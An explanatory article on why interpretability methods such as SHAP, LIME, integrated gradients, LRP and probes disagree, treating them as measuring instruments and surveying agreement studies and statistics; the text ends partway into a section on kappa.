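# Disagreement among interpretability methods as a problem of measurement agreement

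## What does it mean to treat an interpretability method as a measuring instrument?

Interpretability methods take a trained machine-learning model and return a statement or a number about how the model works inside, or why it gave a particular output. People need them because a model consists of thousands to billions of learned numbers, and reading those numbers directly explains very little. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, but two methods run on the same model and input often give different accounts, and the field has no settled way to decide between them. Medicine, psychology and metrology (the science of measurement) have dealt with disagreeing instruments for much longer, and much of what they learned applies to interpretability.

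Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict heart disease from eleven clinical features. They used two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, to explain the model's estimate for one person, Patient 22, which was well below average. SHAP gave its largest downward score, −0.15, to the patient's type of chest pain. LIME gave chest pain type only −0.02 and gave its largest downward score, −0.13, to the absence of angina (pain from a poor blood supply to the heart) during exercise. Both methods scored the slope of one segment of the electrocardiogram as pushing the estimate up.

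Suppose a cardiologist distrusts the low estimate and has time to recheck one item in the record. If she goes by SHAP, she should ask about the chest pain again, since a wrong entry there could explain much of the low estimate, but by LIME that would waste her time and she should look at the exercise test instead. Averaging the scores won't help, because they are on different scales. The choice of method can also decide whether someone trusts the model. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed a data scientist who had seen one explanation score a bankruptcy as counting towards a loan denial and another score it as counting against. The data scientist would have trusted the model given one explanation and distrusted it given the other.

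### What the methods compute

Gradient saliency, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation all return an attribution, which is a list of scores for how much each input feature, such as a word, pixel or table column, contributed to one output. Probes are applied to a model's internals and don't return attributions. Below, f(x) is the model's output on input x, such as a probability of heart disease.

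Gradient saliency measures how sensitive the output is to each feature. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced it for image classifiers. For a given image, the method computes the derivative of one class's score with respect to every pixel, which takes a single backward pass. Plotting the size of each derivative gives a saliency map. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a bright pixel is one where a small change would most change the prediction. Because the derivative only describes the effect of small changes, it can miss a feature that the output depends on. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so x gets no credit, even though it is the function's only input.

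Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as a remedy, adds up derivatives along a route. The user chooses a baseline x′ that stands for "nothing there", often a black image, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, recording the derivative on the way. The score for feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice 20 to 300 calls to the network approximate the integral. For the flat function above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the route and 0 on the second, so the average slope is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. That equals f(2) − f(0), and the match is general: the scores always sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. This property has the name completeness.

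LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It generates many altered copies of an input, collects the model's prediction for each, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. LIME usually keeps only a handful of features, which makes the output easy to read. The scores depend on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses and how LIME alters the input, and Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that a poor choice can make the scores reflect noise instead of the model's behaviour.

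SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a 1953 rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It starts with no features known, reveals them one at a time, and records how much the model's output changes with each one. A feature's score is its average change over every possible order. The scores sum to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. For example, if the average predicted risk is 10% and a patient's is 15%, the scores might be +2 percentage points for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for medication.

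Shapley averaging and integrated gradients can divide credit differently between the same inputs. Suppose the function is min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). If x₁ and x₂ are raised one at a time, the output stays at 0 until both have been raised, so whichever input is raised last gets credit for the whole change of 1. Shapley averaging covers both orders and gives each input ½. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

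SHAP also requires a choice about how to represent unknown features, since most models cannot accept a blank. It can fill the gap with values from reference data or with values that are likely given the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that these two options agree only when the features are statistically independent. Because the number of orders grows so quickly with the number of features, the common version, KernelSHAP, uses a random sample of feature sets.

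Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and distributes it backward through the network one layer at a time. It divides each unit's relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit has 6 units of relevance and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. In the basic scheme, a conservation rule keeps the total the same from layer to layer, and whatever relevance reaches the pixels or words is the attribution. Because the division depends on the network's wiring, two networks that compute exactly the same function can receive different LRP scores. Sundararajan and colleagues count that as a defect, though someone who wants to know about the wiring might not.

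A probe tests whether a model's activations, the numbers its internal units produce while it processes an input, carry a given piece of information. A researcher collects labeled inputs (say, true and false statements), runs the model on them, records the activations at one layer, and trains a small classifier to recover the labels. The researcher then measures the classifier's accuracy on inputs it has not seen. If the classifier is linear, it also gives a direction in activation space that separates the classes. High accuracy means that the activations carry the information, but it does not establish that the model uses it.

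A circuit is a set of model components that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. To look for it, they switch components off or replace their activity with activity from a different input, then keep the components where this damages the behaviour.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to represent a model's activations using a few active features out of many. They then try to interpret each feature, typically by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

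### Two blood-pressure monitors

Suppose a man's systolic blood pressure (the peak with each heartbeat) is 120 millimetres of mercury, and he measures it four times with each of two home monitors. Monitor A shows 128, 129, 128 and 127. Monitor B shows 113, 126, 119 and 122. The measurand, the quantity he is trying to measure, is the systolic pressure in his upper arm while he is seated and rested. Without "seated and rested", several different numbers would be correct. Monitor A has a bias of 8, meaning its readings are about 8 too high however many he takes. Monitor B has almost no bias but a lot of random error, which is scatter that he can reduce by averaging many readings.

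Repeatability is how closely an instrument's readings agree when the same person uses it again on the same arm, minutes apart. Monitor A has good repeatability. Reproducibility is how closely readings agree when some condition changes, such as the nurse, the clinic or the individual device. A monitor's readings can agree to within 1 mmHg at home and still shift by 10 mmHg when someone else wraps the cuff.

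Reliability sounds like repeatability but also depends on who is in the sample. It is the share of the variation in results that reflects real differences between the people measured:

reliability = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of error)

If Monitor B's random error has a standard deviation of 5, and patients' true pressures vary with a standard deviation of 20, its reliability is 400/425, or 0.94. Among athletes whose true pressures vary with a standard deviation of only 5, the same monitor's reliability is 25/50, or 0.5. Its error is the same size in both groups, but its readings distinguish less well between the athletes because their true pressures are closer together.

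An instrument is valid if it measures what people say it measures. Some patients' blood pressure rises when they see a doctor, so an accurate clinic reading may be a poor measure of their usual blood pressure, which is what the doctor wants to know.

Calibration means comparing an instrument's readings with known references. (Machine-learning researchers also use the word for something else, the accuracy of stated probabilities.) A technician might connect Monitor A to a pressure gauge, set it to 60, 120 and 180, and record the errors. The gauge must itself be checked against a better gauge, and so on up to a national standard. This chain of comparisons is called traceability. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from Britain's National Physical Laboratory. A thermocouple measures temperature through a voltage,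 but great heat degrades it, so its readings drift by an unknown amount. The laboratory built one with a small metal ingot inside. When the ingot melts, its known melting point provides a new reference while the thermocouple is still in place. The nearest equivalent in interpretability is a reference model, whose mechanism researchers know because they put it there.

### Agreement, correlation and correctness

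Three questions about a pair of methods are easily confused: whether they agree, whether they correlate, and whether either is right. Blood pressure measurement shows why confusing them leads to mistakes.

If one blood pressure monitor always reads exactly 15 mmHg higher than another, their readings correlate perfectly but never agree. A doctor who treats anyone above 140 would treat a patient based on the first monitor's reading of 145 and send the same patient home based on the second's reading of 130. Conversely, in a group whose pressures all lie between 118 and 122, two monitors might never differ by more than 3 and still show almost no correlation, because the noise is larger than the real differences between patients. Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness, since two monitors with the same sensor fault can give identical readings that are both 10 too high.

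People can make the same mistakes with attributions. If one method's scores are exactly double another's, the two methods rank every feature identically and correlate perfectly but disagree about every amount. This counts as disagreement only if someone needs the amounts. Padmanabhan and colleagues write that agreement between methods increases confidence that a feature is consistently influential, which treats agreement as evidence of correctness. That inference is reasonable only to the extent that the methods would not make the same mistake. LIME and KernelSHAP could do so, because both feed the model altered inputs that may be unlike anything in its training data.

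It is hard to check directly whether an attribution method is correct, because a surprising result can come from either the method or the model. A surprising blood pressure reading is ambiguous in the same way, since the patient may be unusual or the cuff may be faulty. When an attribution highlights the background of a photograph, either the method has gone wrong or the model really does rely on the background. Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an empirical test that would distinguish a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method, but could not think of one that did.

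### How far the analogy goes

An interpretability method is quite similar to a measuring instrument in its procedure. It is a fixed set of steps, with settings that someone has to choose, that produces a number.

| Method | What the number is | What the user has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Change in the score per unit change in a feature | Which output to explain |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the output's difference from the baseline | Baseline, number of steps |
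| LIME | Coefficient in a local linear model | Neighbourhood width, way of altering inputs, number of samples |
| SHAP | Share of the difference from the average prediction | Meaning of "unknown", reference data, number of samples |
| LRP | Share of the output score | Rule for splitting relevance in each layer |
| Probe | Accuracy on unseen inputs | Layer, labelled data, type of classifier |

Some interpretability methods have random error in the literal sense. KernelSHAP samples random sets of features and LIME samples random alterations of the input, so rerunning either on the same input changes the scores, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out. Changing a baseline or a reference dataset changes the measurement conditions, so the effect on the scores is a matter of reproducibility. The same paper distinguishes attributions that change because the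 model's prediction has changed from those that change while the prediction stays the same. A doctor similarly distinguishes a rise in a patient's blood pressure from drift in the monitor.

Interpretability methods can also fail in the same way as other measuring instruments. A broken blood-pressure monitor usually still shows a plausible reading, such as 131. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) argues that measurements inside language models can likewise fail by producing a plausible number instead of an error, so that the fault is mistaken for a finding.

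Interpretability researchers can repeat a measurement more easily than doctors can, because a patient's blood pressure changes from minute to minute, while a frozen model stays the same and anyone with a copy can measure it again. But some methods are repeatable simply because they have no random step. Gradient saliency, for example, returns essentially the same map every time for the same input and frozen model, whether or not the map means anything.

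The analogy is much weaker on units. Both monitors report millimetres of mercury. SHAP's −0.15 for Patient 22 is 15 percentage points of predicted risk, relative to the average patient, while LIME's −0.13 is a weight in a local approximation, and LIME's scores need not add up to any particular total. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) credits completeness with grounding the meaning of a score's size and sign, but two complete methods can still measure from different starting points. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable, and they judged disagreement by top features, order and sign instead.

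Often the methods also lack an agreed measurand, which is probably the more serious gap. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026), which discusses trained models used as measuring devices, observes that temperature is defined independently of any particular thermometer. How much a feature contributed has no such independent definition. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method defines importance through its own assumptions, and that asking which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed. Two attribution methods that differ may each be right about a different quantity, whereas if two thermometers measuring the same temperature differ by more than their noise, at least one is wrong.

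Psychology is a closer comparison than thermometry, then, because intelligence and extraversion have no physical reference standard. Psychologists infer such traits from indirect signs and argue about whether the test captures the trait. In the tradition of construct validity, which *What Do Learned Models Measure?* draws on, systematic disagreement between acceptable procedures is evidence that the measurement has failed. This view is stricter than Sarpong and Commey's, and it fits best where people treat the methods' results as answers to the same question, as the cardiologist has to.

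Calls for a measurement science of AI are much newer than saliency maps or integrated gradients. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), which grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, lists metrology among its research priorities for AI risk assessment. It finds that current approaches generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and that benchmarks and audits often have weak validity. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) calls for a formal theory that combines metrology with psychometrics and the mathematics of measurement scales. He acknowledges that the attributes of interest are partly ill-defined, that observation is mostly indirect, and that researchers do not always know the right units in advance. Both documents are about AI systems in general. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026)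 focuses on interpretability. It grades four common families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and finds that none meets all three standards.

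## How much do the methods disagree?

The first measurements came from a debate about attention. Many language models compute attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each word while it processes the others, and a large weight seems to show that the word mattered. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested this idea by comparing how attention weights and two simple attribution methods ranked words. The rankings correlated only weakly, and Jain and Wallace concluded that attention is not explanation. Other researchers then ran the same test and presented a higher correlation as evidence that their own version of attention was faithful to the model.

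The test assumes that the attribution methods agree with one another. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) found that in most cases they don't. A longer version, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), gives the full design, which covers LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT resembles LRP, but it compares each unit's activity on the input with its activity on a baseline and passes the difference back through the network. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate Shapley values, using integrated gradients and DeepLIFT respectively.

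Neely and colleagues applied these methods, along with attention, to two kinds of language model, DistilBERT and a BiLSTM. DistilBERT is a small model that uses the transformer architecture, as today's large language models do. The BiLSTM is an older design that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. On two of the five datasets, the models judged whether a film review was positive. On the other three, they judged how two sentences were related, such as whether one implies the other. The researchers trained each model three times from different random seeds and explained 500 test examples each time.

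The measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs in an input that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and a tau of 0.1 means that the methods order about 55% of pairs the same way. The table gives the lowest and highest average tau among the five datasets.

| Pair of methods | DistilBERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
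| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.39 to 0.55 | 0.65 to 0.97 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.58 to 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 to 0.22 | 0.25 to 0.87 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.11 to 0.29 | 0.21 to 0.65 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.22 to 0.81 |
| Attention and any other method | 0.05 to 0.27 | 0.01 to 0.32 |

Attention agreed poorly with the attribution methods on both models, but on DistilBERT most of the attribution methods agreed no better with each other. The oddest result is that Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which are supposed to approximate the same quantity, gave nearly unrelated results on DistilBERT.

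These numbers make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it looks in the explanations themselves. For the film review "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial," five of the six methods highlighted "technically", and the highlighted sentences look similar at first glance. But the average tau for this example was 0.01. Tau gives the order of "the" and "is" as much weight as the order of "technically" and "interesting", so two methods can highlight mostly the same important words and still have a tau near zero. Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging attention by its correlation with attribution methods.

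### What data scientists mean by disagreement

Krishna and colleagues based their measures of disagreement on interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. Krishna's team recruited through explainability groups and mailing lists at three American companies, so the participants were unusually likely to run several methods and notice conflicts.

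Of the 25 interviewees, 21 cared about which features ranked highest, 19 about whether each counted for or against the prediction, and 18 about the order of the top features. Sixteen also checked the order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four use only the top features, meaning the k features with the largest absolute scores, where the user chooses k. The other two compare the rankings of any set of features the user selects.

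Suppose two methods explain a loan decision. Method A's top four features, in order, are salary (+), credit score (+), debt (−) and age (+). Method B's are salary (+), credit score (−), age (+) and years in the job (+), with debt in fifth place. For the last two measures, suppose the user is interested in salary, credit score, debt and age.

| Measure | What it calculates | Example |
|---|---|---|
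| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 3/4 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 2/4 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 2/4 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same position and sign | 1/4 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings of the selected features | 0.80 |
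| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of selected features that both methods put in the same order | 5/6 |

The same two explanations score anywhere from 0.25 to 0.83 depending on the measure, so a report that "agreement was 0.8" means little unless it names the measure used. The score that unrelated methods would reach by chance also differs between measures.

### Tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods: gradient saliency, integrated gradients, gradient × input and SmoothGrad. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. SmoothGrad averages the derivatives over many slightly noisy copies of the input. For the methods that depend on a number of samples or steps, they raised that number until the scores settled or the number was well above the usual recommendation, so sampling noise probably explains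 little of the disagreement they found.

Two of their datasets were tables. COMPAS has seven features describing criminal defendants, and the models predicted whether a commercial algorithm had rated each defendant a high or low risk of reoffending. German Credit has twenty features describing loan applicants. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a gradient-boosted tree model on each table. They also explained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and an LSTM that sorts news sentences by topic.

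For the neural network on COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues found that most pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. They counted 10 of the 15 pairs in their preprint and 14 in the version published in 2024. A negative correlation is worse than no correlation, because features ranked high by one method tend to be ranked low by the other. But a pair's average correlation across all defendants could still be positive even if it was negative for some of them.

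On news text, the researchers compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so on average at most about one of the 11 words had the same position in both lists. Feature agreement was higher, for example 0.61 between gradient saliency and gradient × input. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4.

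The image results contain both the best and the worst agreement in the study. For LIME and KernelSHAP, the researchers divided each photograph into regions, called super-pixels, and scored each region. The rank correlation between the two methods was 0.90, and even rank agreement was 0.85. For the gradient methods, they scored individual pixels, and the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Scoring larger areas may well produce more agreement, but the methods differed too, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

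### Which methods agree with each other

On tabular data, Krishna and colleagues found two pairs of gradient methods that consistently agreed strongly: gradient saliency with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. This makes sense because gradient × input and integrated gradients multiply the derivatives by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline, and the other two methods don't.

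Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, repeated the COMPAS comparison and found the same disagreement, which they attribute mainly to methods measuring effects in different ways. They also point out that algebra guarantees some agreement. In networks that use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, the basic LRP rule gives exactly the same scores as gradient × input. Running both on such a network therefore doesn't test whether two different methods agree.

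Methods seem to agree more when they share a calculation than when they share a goal. Grad-SHAP agreed far better with integrated gradients, from which it borrows its calculation, than with Deep-SHAP, which has the same theoretical goal. Even similar calculations do not always produce agreement. Koenen and Wright describe integrated gradients and one version of DeepLIFT as remarkably similar in practice. The tau between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT was above 0.7 for the BiLSTM on film reviews, but it never exceeded 0.22 for DistilBERT.

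The pattern also appears in methods that score how much each training example contributed to a model's output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 of these methods on language models, drawn from four families based on gradients, the model's internal activations, text embeddings and shared words. Alignment was high within each family, but methods from different families were not reliable substitutes for one another.

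Counterfactual explanations also disagree. They state what would have to change for the model to decide differently ("with £3,000 less debt, the loan would have been approved"). *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024), which draws on some 92,000 explanations, reports "alarmingly high" disagreement. It adds that someone with several counterfactuals to choose from could pick one that includes a feature they want in the explanation or omits one they don't.

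### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues ran a second study with 25 people, 13 from academia and 12 from industry. Each person saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network and judged how much the explanations in each pair agreed. Half of the responses were "mostly disagree" and another 18% were "completely disagree", while only 4% were "completely agree". According to an appendix, the researchers chose the defendant for whom each pair of methods gave the most correlated rankings, so a typical case would presumably have shown more disagreement.

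Participants who saw a disagreement then had to choose which explanation to rely on, and in 38% of cases they answered that it depends. They chose KernelSHAP in about two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it, but their reasons had little to do with the prediction being explained. Suitability for tabular data made up over a third of the reasons for preferring KernelSHAP and over half of the reasons for preferring LIME. Familiarity made up another quarter of the reasons for KernelSHAP. Most of those who chose integrated gradients cited its paper, which shows improvements over earlier methods.

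When asked how they handle such conflicts in their own work, 86% of respondents described rules of thumb or said they were unsure. A few mentioned using a metric to check how well an explanation fitted the model.

### Newer comparisons and language models

SHAP and LIME still disagree in recent work. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examines a credit-risk system that combines several models. When feature importance was averaged over many applicants, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features. Kendall's tau on those eight was only 0.43, which means the two methods put 20 of the 28 pairs in the same order. With so few features, that much agreement could easily be chance. Home ownership ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. SHAP's rankings for the different models in the system agreed more closely than the SHAP and LIME rankings did, so changing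 the method made more difference than changing the model.

Disagreement can also carry over into training. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used attribution methods to score a language model's written explanations for consistency with its answers. LIME and a version of integrated gradients ranked the same explanations for 10,880 commonsense questions and put the same one first only about 20% of the time. Training models to give explanations that scored better under one method produced improvements that mostly disappeared when the explanations were scored with the other. A developer who both trained and checked with LIME would have seen scores improve, with no sign that the improvement depended on the choice of method.

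Neither Neely and colleagues nor Krishna and colleagues tested LRP or probes, so their large tables of head-to-head results cover LIME, SHAP and methods related to gradients. LRP also needed new rules for transformers, because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and the original rules don't specify how to divide the credit between them. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, while AttnLRP also sends relevance back through them.

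*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares both variants with leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time and records how much the output changes. On film reviews, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for CP-LRP's scores and only 0.22 for AttnLRP's. The researchers also built two small attention networks that compute the same function but multiply their matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out was about 0.07 on one network and −0.07 on the other, so its scores depended on the order of multiplication. Integrated gradients, which is unaffected by that order, also did poorly, with a correlation of −0.37.

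The two variants look much more alike in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which uses attribution to diagnose 60 failures of language models on realistic benchmarks. They differed only marginally in a test that masks the highest-scoring tokens (words or pieces of words), with results of 1.7 tokens for AttnLRP and 2.0 for CP-LRP. In one failure, the model wrote a comma even though the instructions did not allow any. Both variants gave high scores to "not allowed" and "commas" in the instructions, while plain gradients gave those words less weight.

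Neither result directly measures how well CP-LRP and AttnLRP agree. If the two variants had correlations of 0.52 and 0.22 with leave-one-out on a single sentence, their correlation with each other could be anywhere from −0.72 to 0.95. Two methods can also do equally well on a masking test while ranking most of the words differently, because the test depends mainly on the few top-ranked words.

Agreement between attention weights and other methods has not improved much since 2021. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) compares raw attention weights with Shapley interaction values, which credit words for their joint effect. In a preliminary look at selected sentences, the correlations were weak and inconsistent.

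### Comparisons inside the model

Probes and sparse autoencoders don't score input features, so researchers compare them in other ways. A linear probe gives a direction in activation space, and so does each feature of a sparse autoencoder. Steering also uses a direction, which researchers add to the activations while the model runs to push the output towards a concept such as positive sentiment. Researchers usually compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

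By this standard the methods agree moderately well. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) cites results for 17 concepts in which the best-matching sparse autoencoder feature had a cosine of 0.51 to 0.84 with the concept's direction (angles of about 59° to 33°). These values are far from chance but also far from a perfect match, which would be surprising because one concept typically spreads across many features.

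*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) looks at several ways of choosing which autoencoder features to steer with. The features closest to a probe's direction consistently ranked near the top under every selection method, but some features that were almost as close ranked low. The researchers suggest that the autoencoder had split one concept into several similar features, and that the ones that responded less strongly ranked low as a result. Someone who looked only at the top of the list would find good agreement with the probe but miss the concept's other features.

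A direction that is good for detecting a concept may not be equally good for changing the model's behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests separately how well detection and steering directions transfer between models from three families. Probes kept most of their performance after the transfer. The steering direction, which was the difference between the average activations for two classes of text, lost more of its effect in most pairs of models. Two models can therefore look more similar when compared by probing than by steering.

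*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compares the widest range of methods on the same internal features. Using 116 features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, they trained a probe, a small neural network, to tell positive from negative film reviews. They then scored how much each feature contributed to the probe's output. The rank correlation was 0.80 between integrated gradients and a version of gradient × input, 0.62 between SHAP and integrated gradients, and 0.42 between SHAP and gradient × input. The size of the probe's own weights, sometimes read as a measure of importance, was unrelated to all three, with correlations of 0.04 or less.

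They also changed each feature directly inside GPT-2 and measured how far this shifted its next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful". The size of that effect correlated at only 0.20 to 0.28 with the scores from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input, and the scores didn't predict its direction. Part of this gap is expected because the attribution methods were explaining the probe, while the interventions tested GPT-2. But researchers often train a probe to learn about the underlying model, and here three methods that agreed fairly well about the probe were poor predictors of how changing a feature would affect GPT-2.

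For circuits, some comparisons are between a slow method and a faster approximation of it. The slow method, activation patching, replaces a component's activity with activity from a different input. Doing this for every component takes a lot of compute, so attribution patching estimates the result from gradients. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients from LRP and gets closer to the results of activation patching. The faster methods are meant only to reproduce those results, so a mismatch is an error in the estimate.

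### Do more features or more complex models make it worse?

Krishna and colleagues suspected that disagreement grows with the number of features. The methods disagreed more on German Credit (twenty features) than on COMPAS (seven), and more on text than on either tabular dataset. But having more features automatically lowers some of the agreement measures, because a longer list has more positions where two methods can differ. The datasets also differ in many other ways.

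The number of features alone is a poor predictor of how much the methods disagree. The published version added two more tabular datasets, the larger with 128 features. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement did not change drastically between 7 features and 128, except that LIME and KernelSHAP correlated substantially less with the other methods on the largest dataset. In Neely and colleagues' study, one film-review dataset has much longer texts than the other. LIME and integrated gradients agreed better on the longer reviews with the BiLSTM (0.65 against 0.50) but worse with DistilBERT (0.11 against 0.29).

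There is stronger evidence that disagreement increases with model complexity. On both original tables, Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement for the neural network was similar to or greater than that for logistic regression. Attribution methods also agreed much less on DistilBERT than on the BiLSTM, though the two models also differ in architecture and training.

Xie and Al-Moubayed provide a cleaner test because they also ran the same methods on a linear probe. SHAP, integrated gradients and their version of gradient × input gave identical scores on that probe. The scores had to match because a linear model has the same slope everywhere, so with a shared baseline each method reduces to the feature's weight times its distance from the baseline. The correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 appeared only with the neural-network probe, which had a single hidden layer of 32 units. The slope of such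 a network can vary, and gradient × input uses the slope at the input while integrated gradients averages it along a path from the baseline. Gradient saliency would still disagree with the other three methods on a linear model because it uses the weight alone, so a feature with a large weight and a value near its baseline would rank high under saliency and near the bottom under the others.

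## Which statistic should measure the agreement?

The form of the results narrows the choice of agreement measure. Two methods for finding circuits can disagree only about which components to include. Other methods return rankings or scores, and the scores from two methods may be in different units. Statisticians developed measures for all of these cases decades ago, mostly for doctors, psychologists and people who classify texts.

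### Selected features

When two methods each select k features out of n, the simplest statistic is the number of features they have in common divided by k, which Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement. But unrelated methods also have some features in common. If both select at random, they share k²/n features on average. COMPAS has only seven features, so two random top-five lists share an average of 25/7, or about 3.6, which gives an average feature agreement of 0.71.

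Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, gives a correction. She wanted to know whether a procedure that selects features for a classifier would select the same ones when run again, but her formula works just as well for two different methods:

corrected overlap = (r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n)

Here r is the number of features that the two lists share. The result is 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones. If two methods share four of their top five COMPAS features, their feature agreement is 0.80, but their corrected overlap is (4 − 3.57)/(5 − 3.57) = 0.30. Two random lists would share at least four features about half the time, so a single result like this is almost no evidence that the methods are related.

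The correction matters less when the lists are short compared with the number of features. For 11 words out of about 44, as in the news sentences, chance agreement is 0.25, so the feature agreement of 0.61 between gradient saliency and gradient × input becomes (0.61 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.48. This is approximate because sentences differ in length, and a careful analysis would correct each sentence before averaging. Even so, corrected agreement is lower on COMPAS than on news text, although the uncorrected value was higher on COMPAS (0.80 compared with 0.61).

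Chance levels also differ a lot between Krishna and colleagues' six measures. The table shows each measure's average for two random explanations, assuming their signs are random too.

| Measure | Top 5 of 7 features | Top 11 of 44 words |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Sign agreement | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Rank agreement | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.50 | 0.50 |
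| Rank correlation | 0 | 0 |

A rank agreement of 0.10 on the news sentences would be well above chance, but a feature agreement of 0.60 on COMPAS would be the lowest score possible. COMPAS has seven features, so any two lists of five share at least three.

Jaccard overlap is the number of items in both lists divided by the number in at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Every item that appears in only one list lowers the Jaccard overlap, and items in neither list have no effect. It works for lists of different lengths but does not correct for chance. Two random top-five lists drawn from seven items have an average overlap of 0.57. Kuncheva generated random sequences of features and found that Jaccard overlap rose as the lists got longer, while her own index stayed near zero.

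Her formula only works for lists of equal length, and two methods rarely return circuits of exactly the same size. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, checked 15 existing measures against five requirements. A measure should handle lists of any length, fall whenever the selections become more variable, stay within fixed bounds, reach its maximum only when all the lists are identical, and have a constant average when the selections are random. None of the 15 met all five, so they designed one that does and derived confidence intervals for it. They also repeat a warning that, because there are so many measures, researchers may come to favour whichever one makes their own method look most stable.

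### Rare selections and the dispute over kappa

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Suppose two methods for finding circuits each select 12 of these heads, with 6 in common.

| | B selects | B leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A selects | 6 | 6 |
| A leaves out | 6 | 126 |

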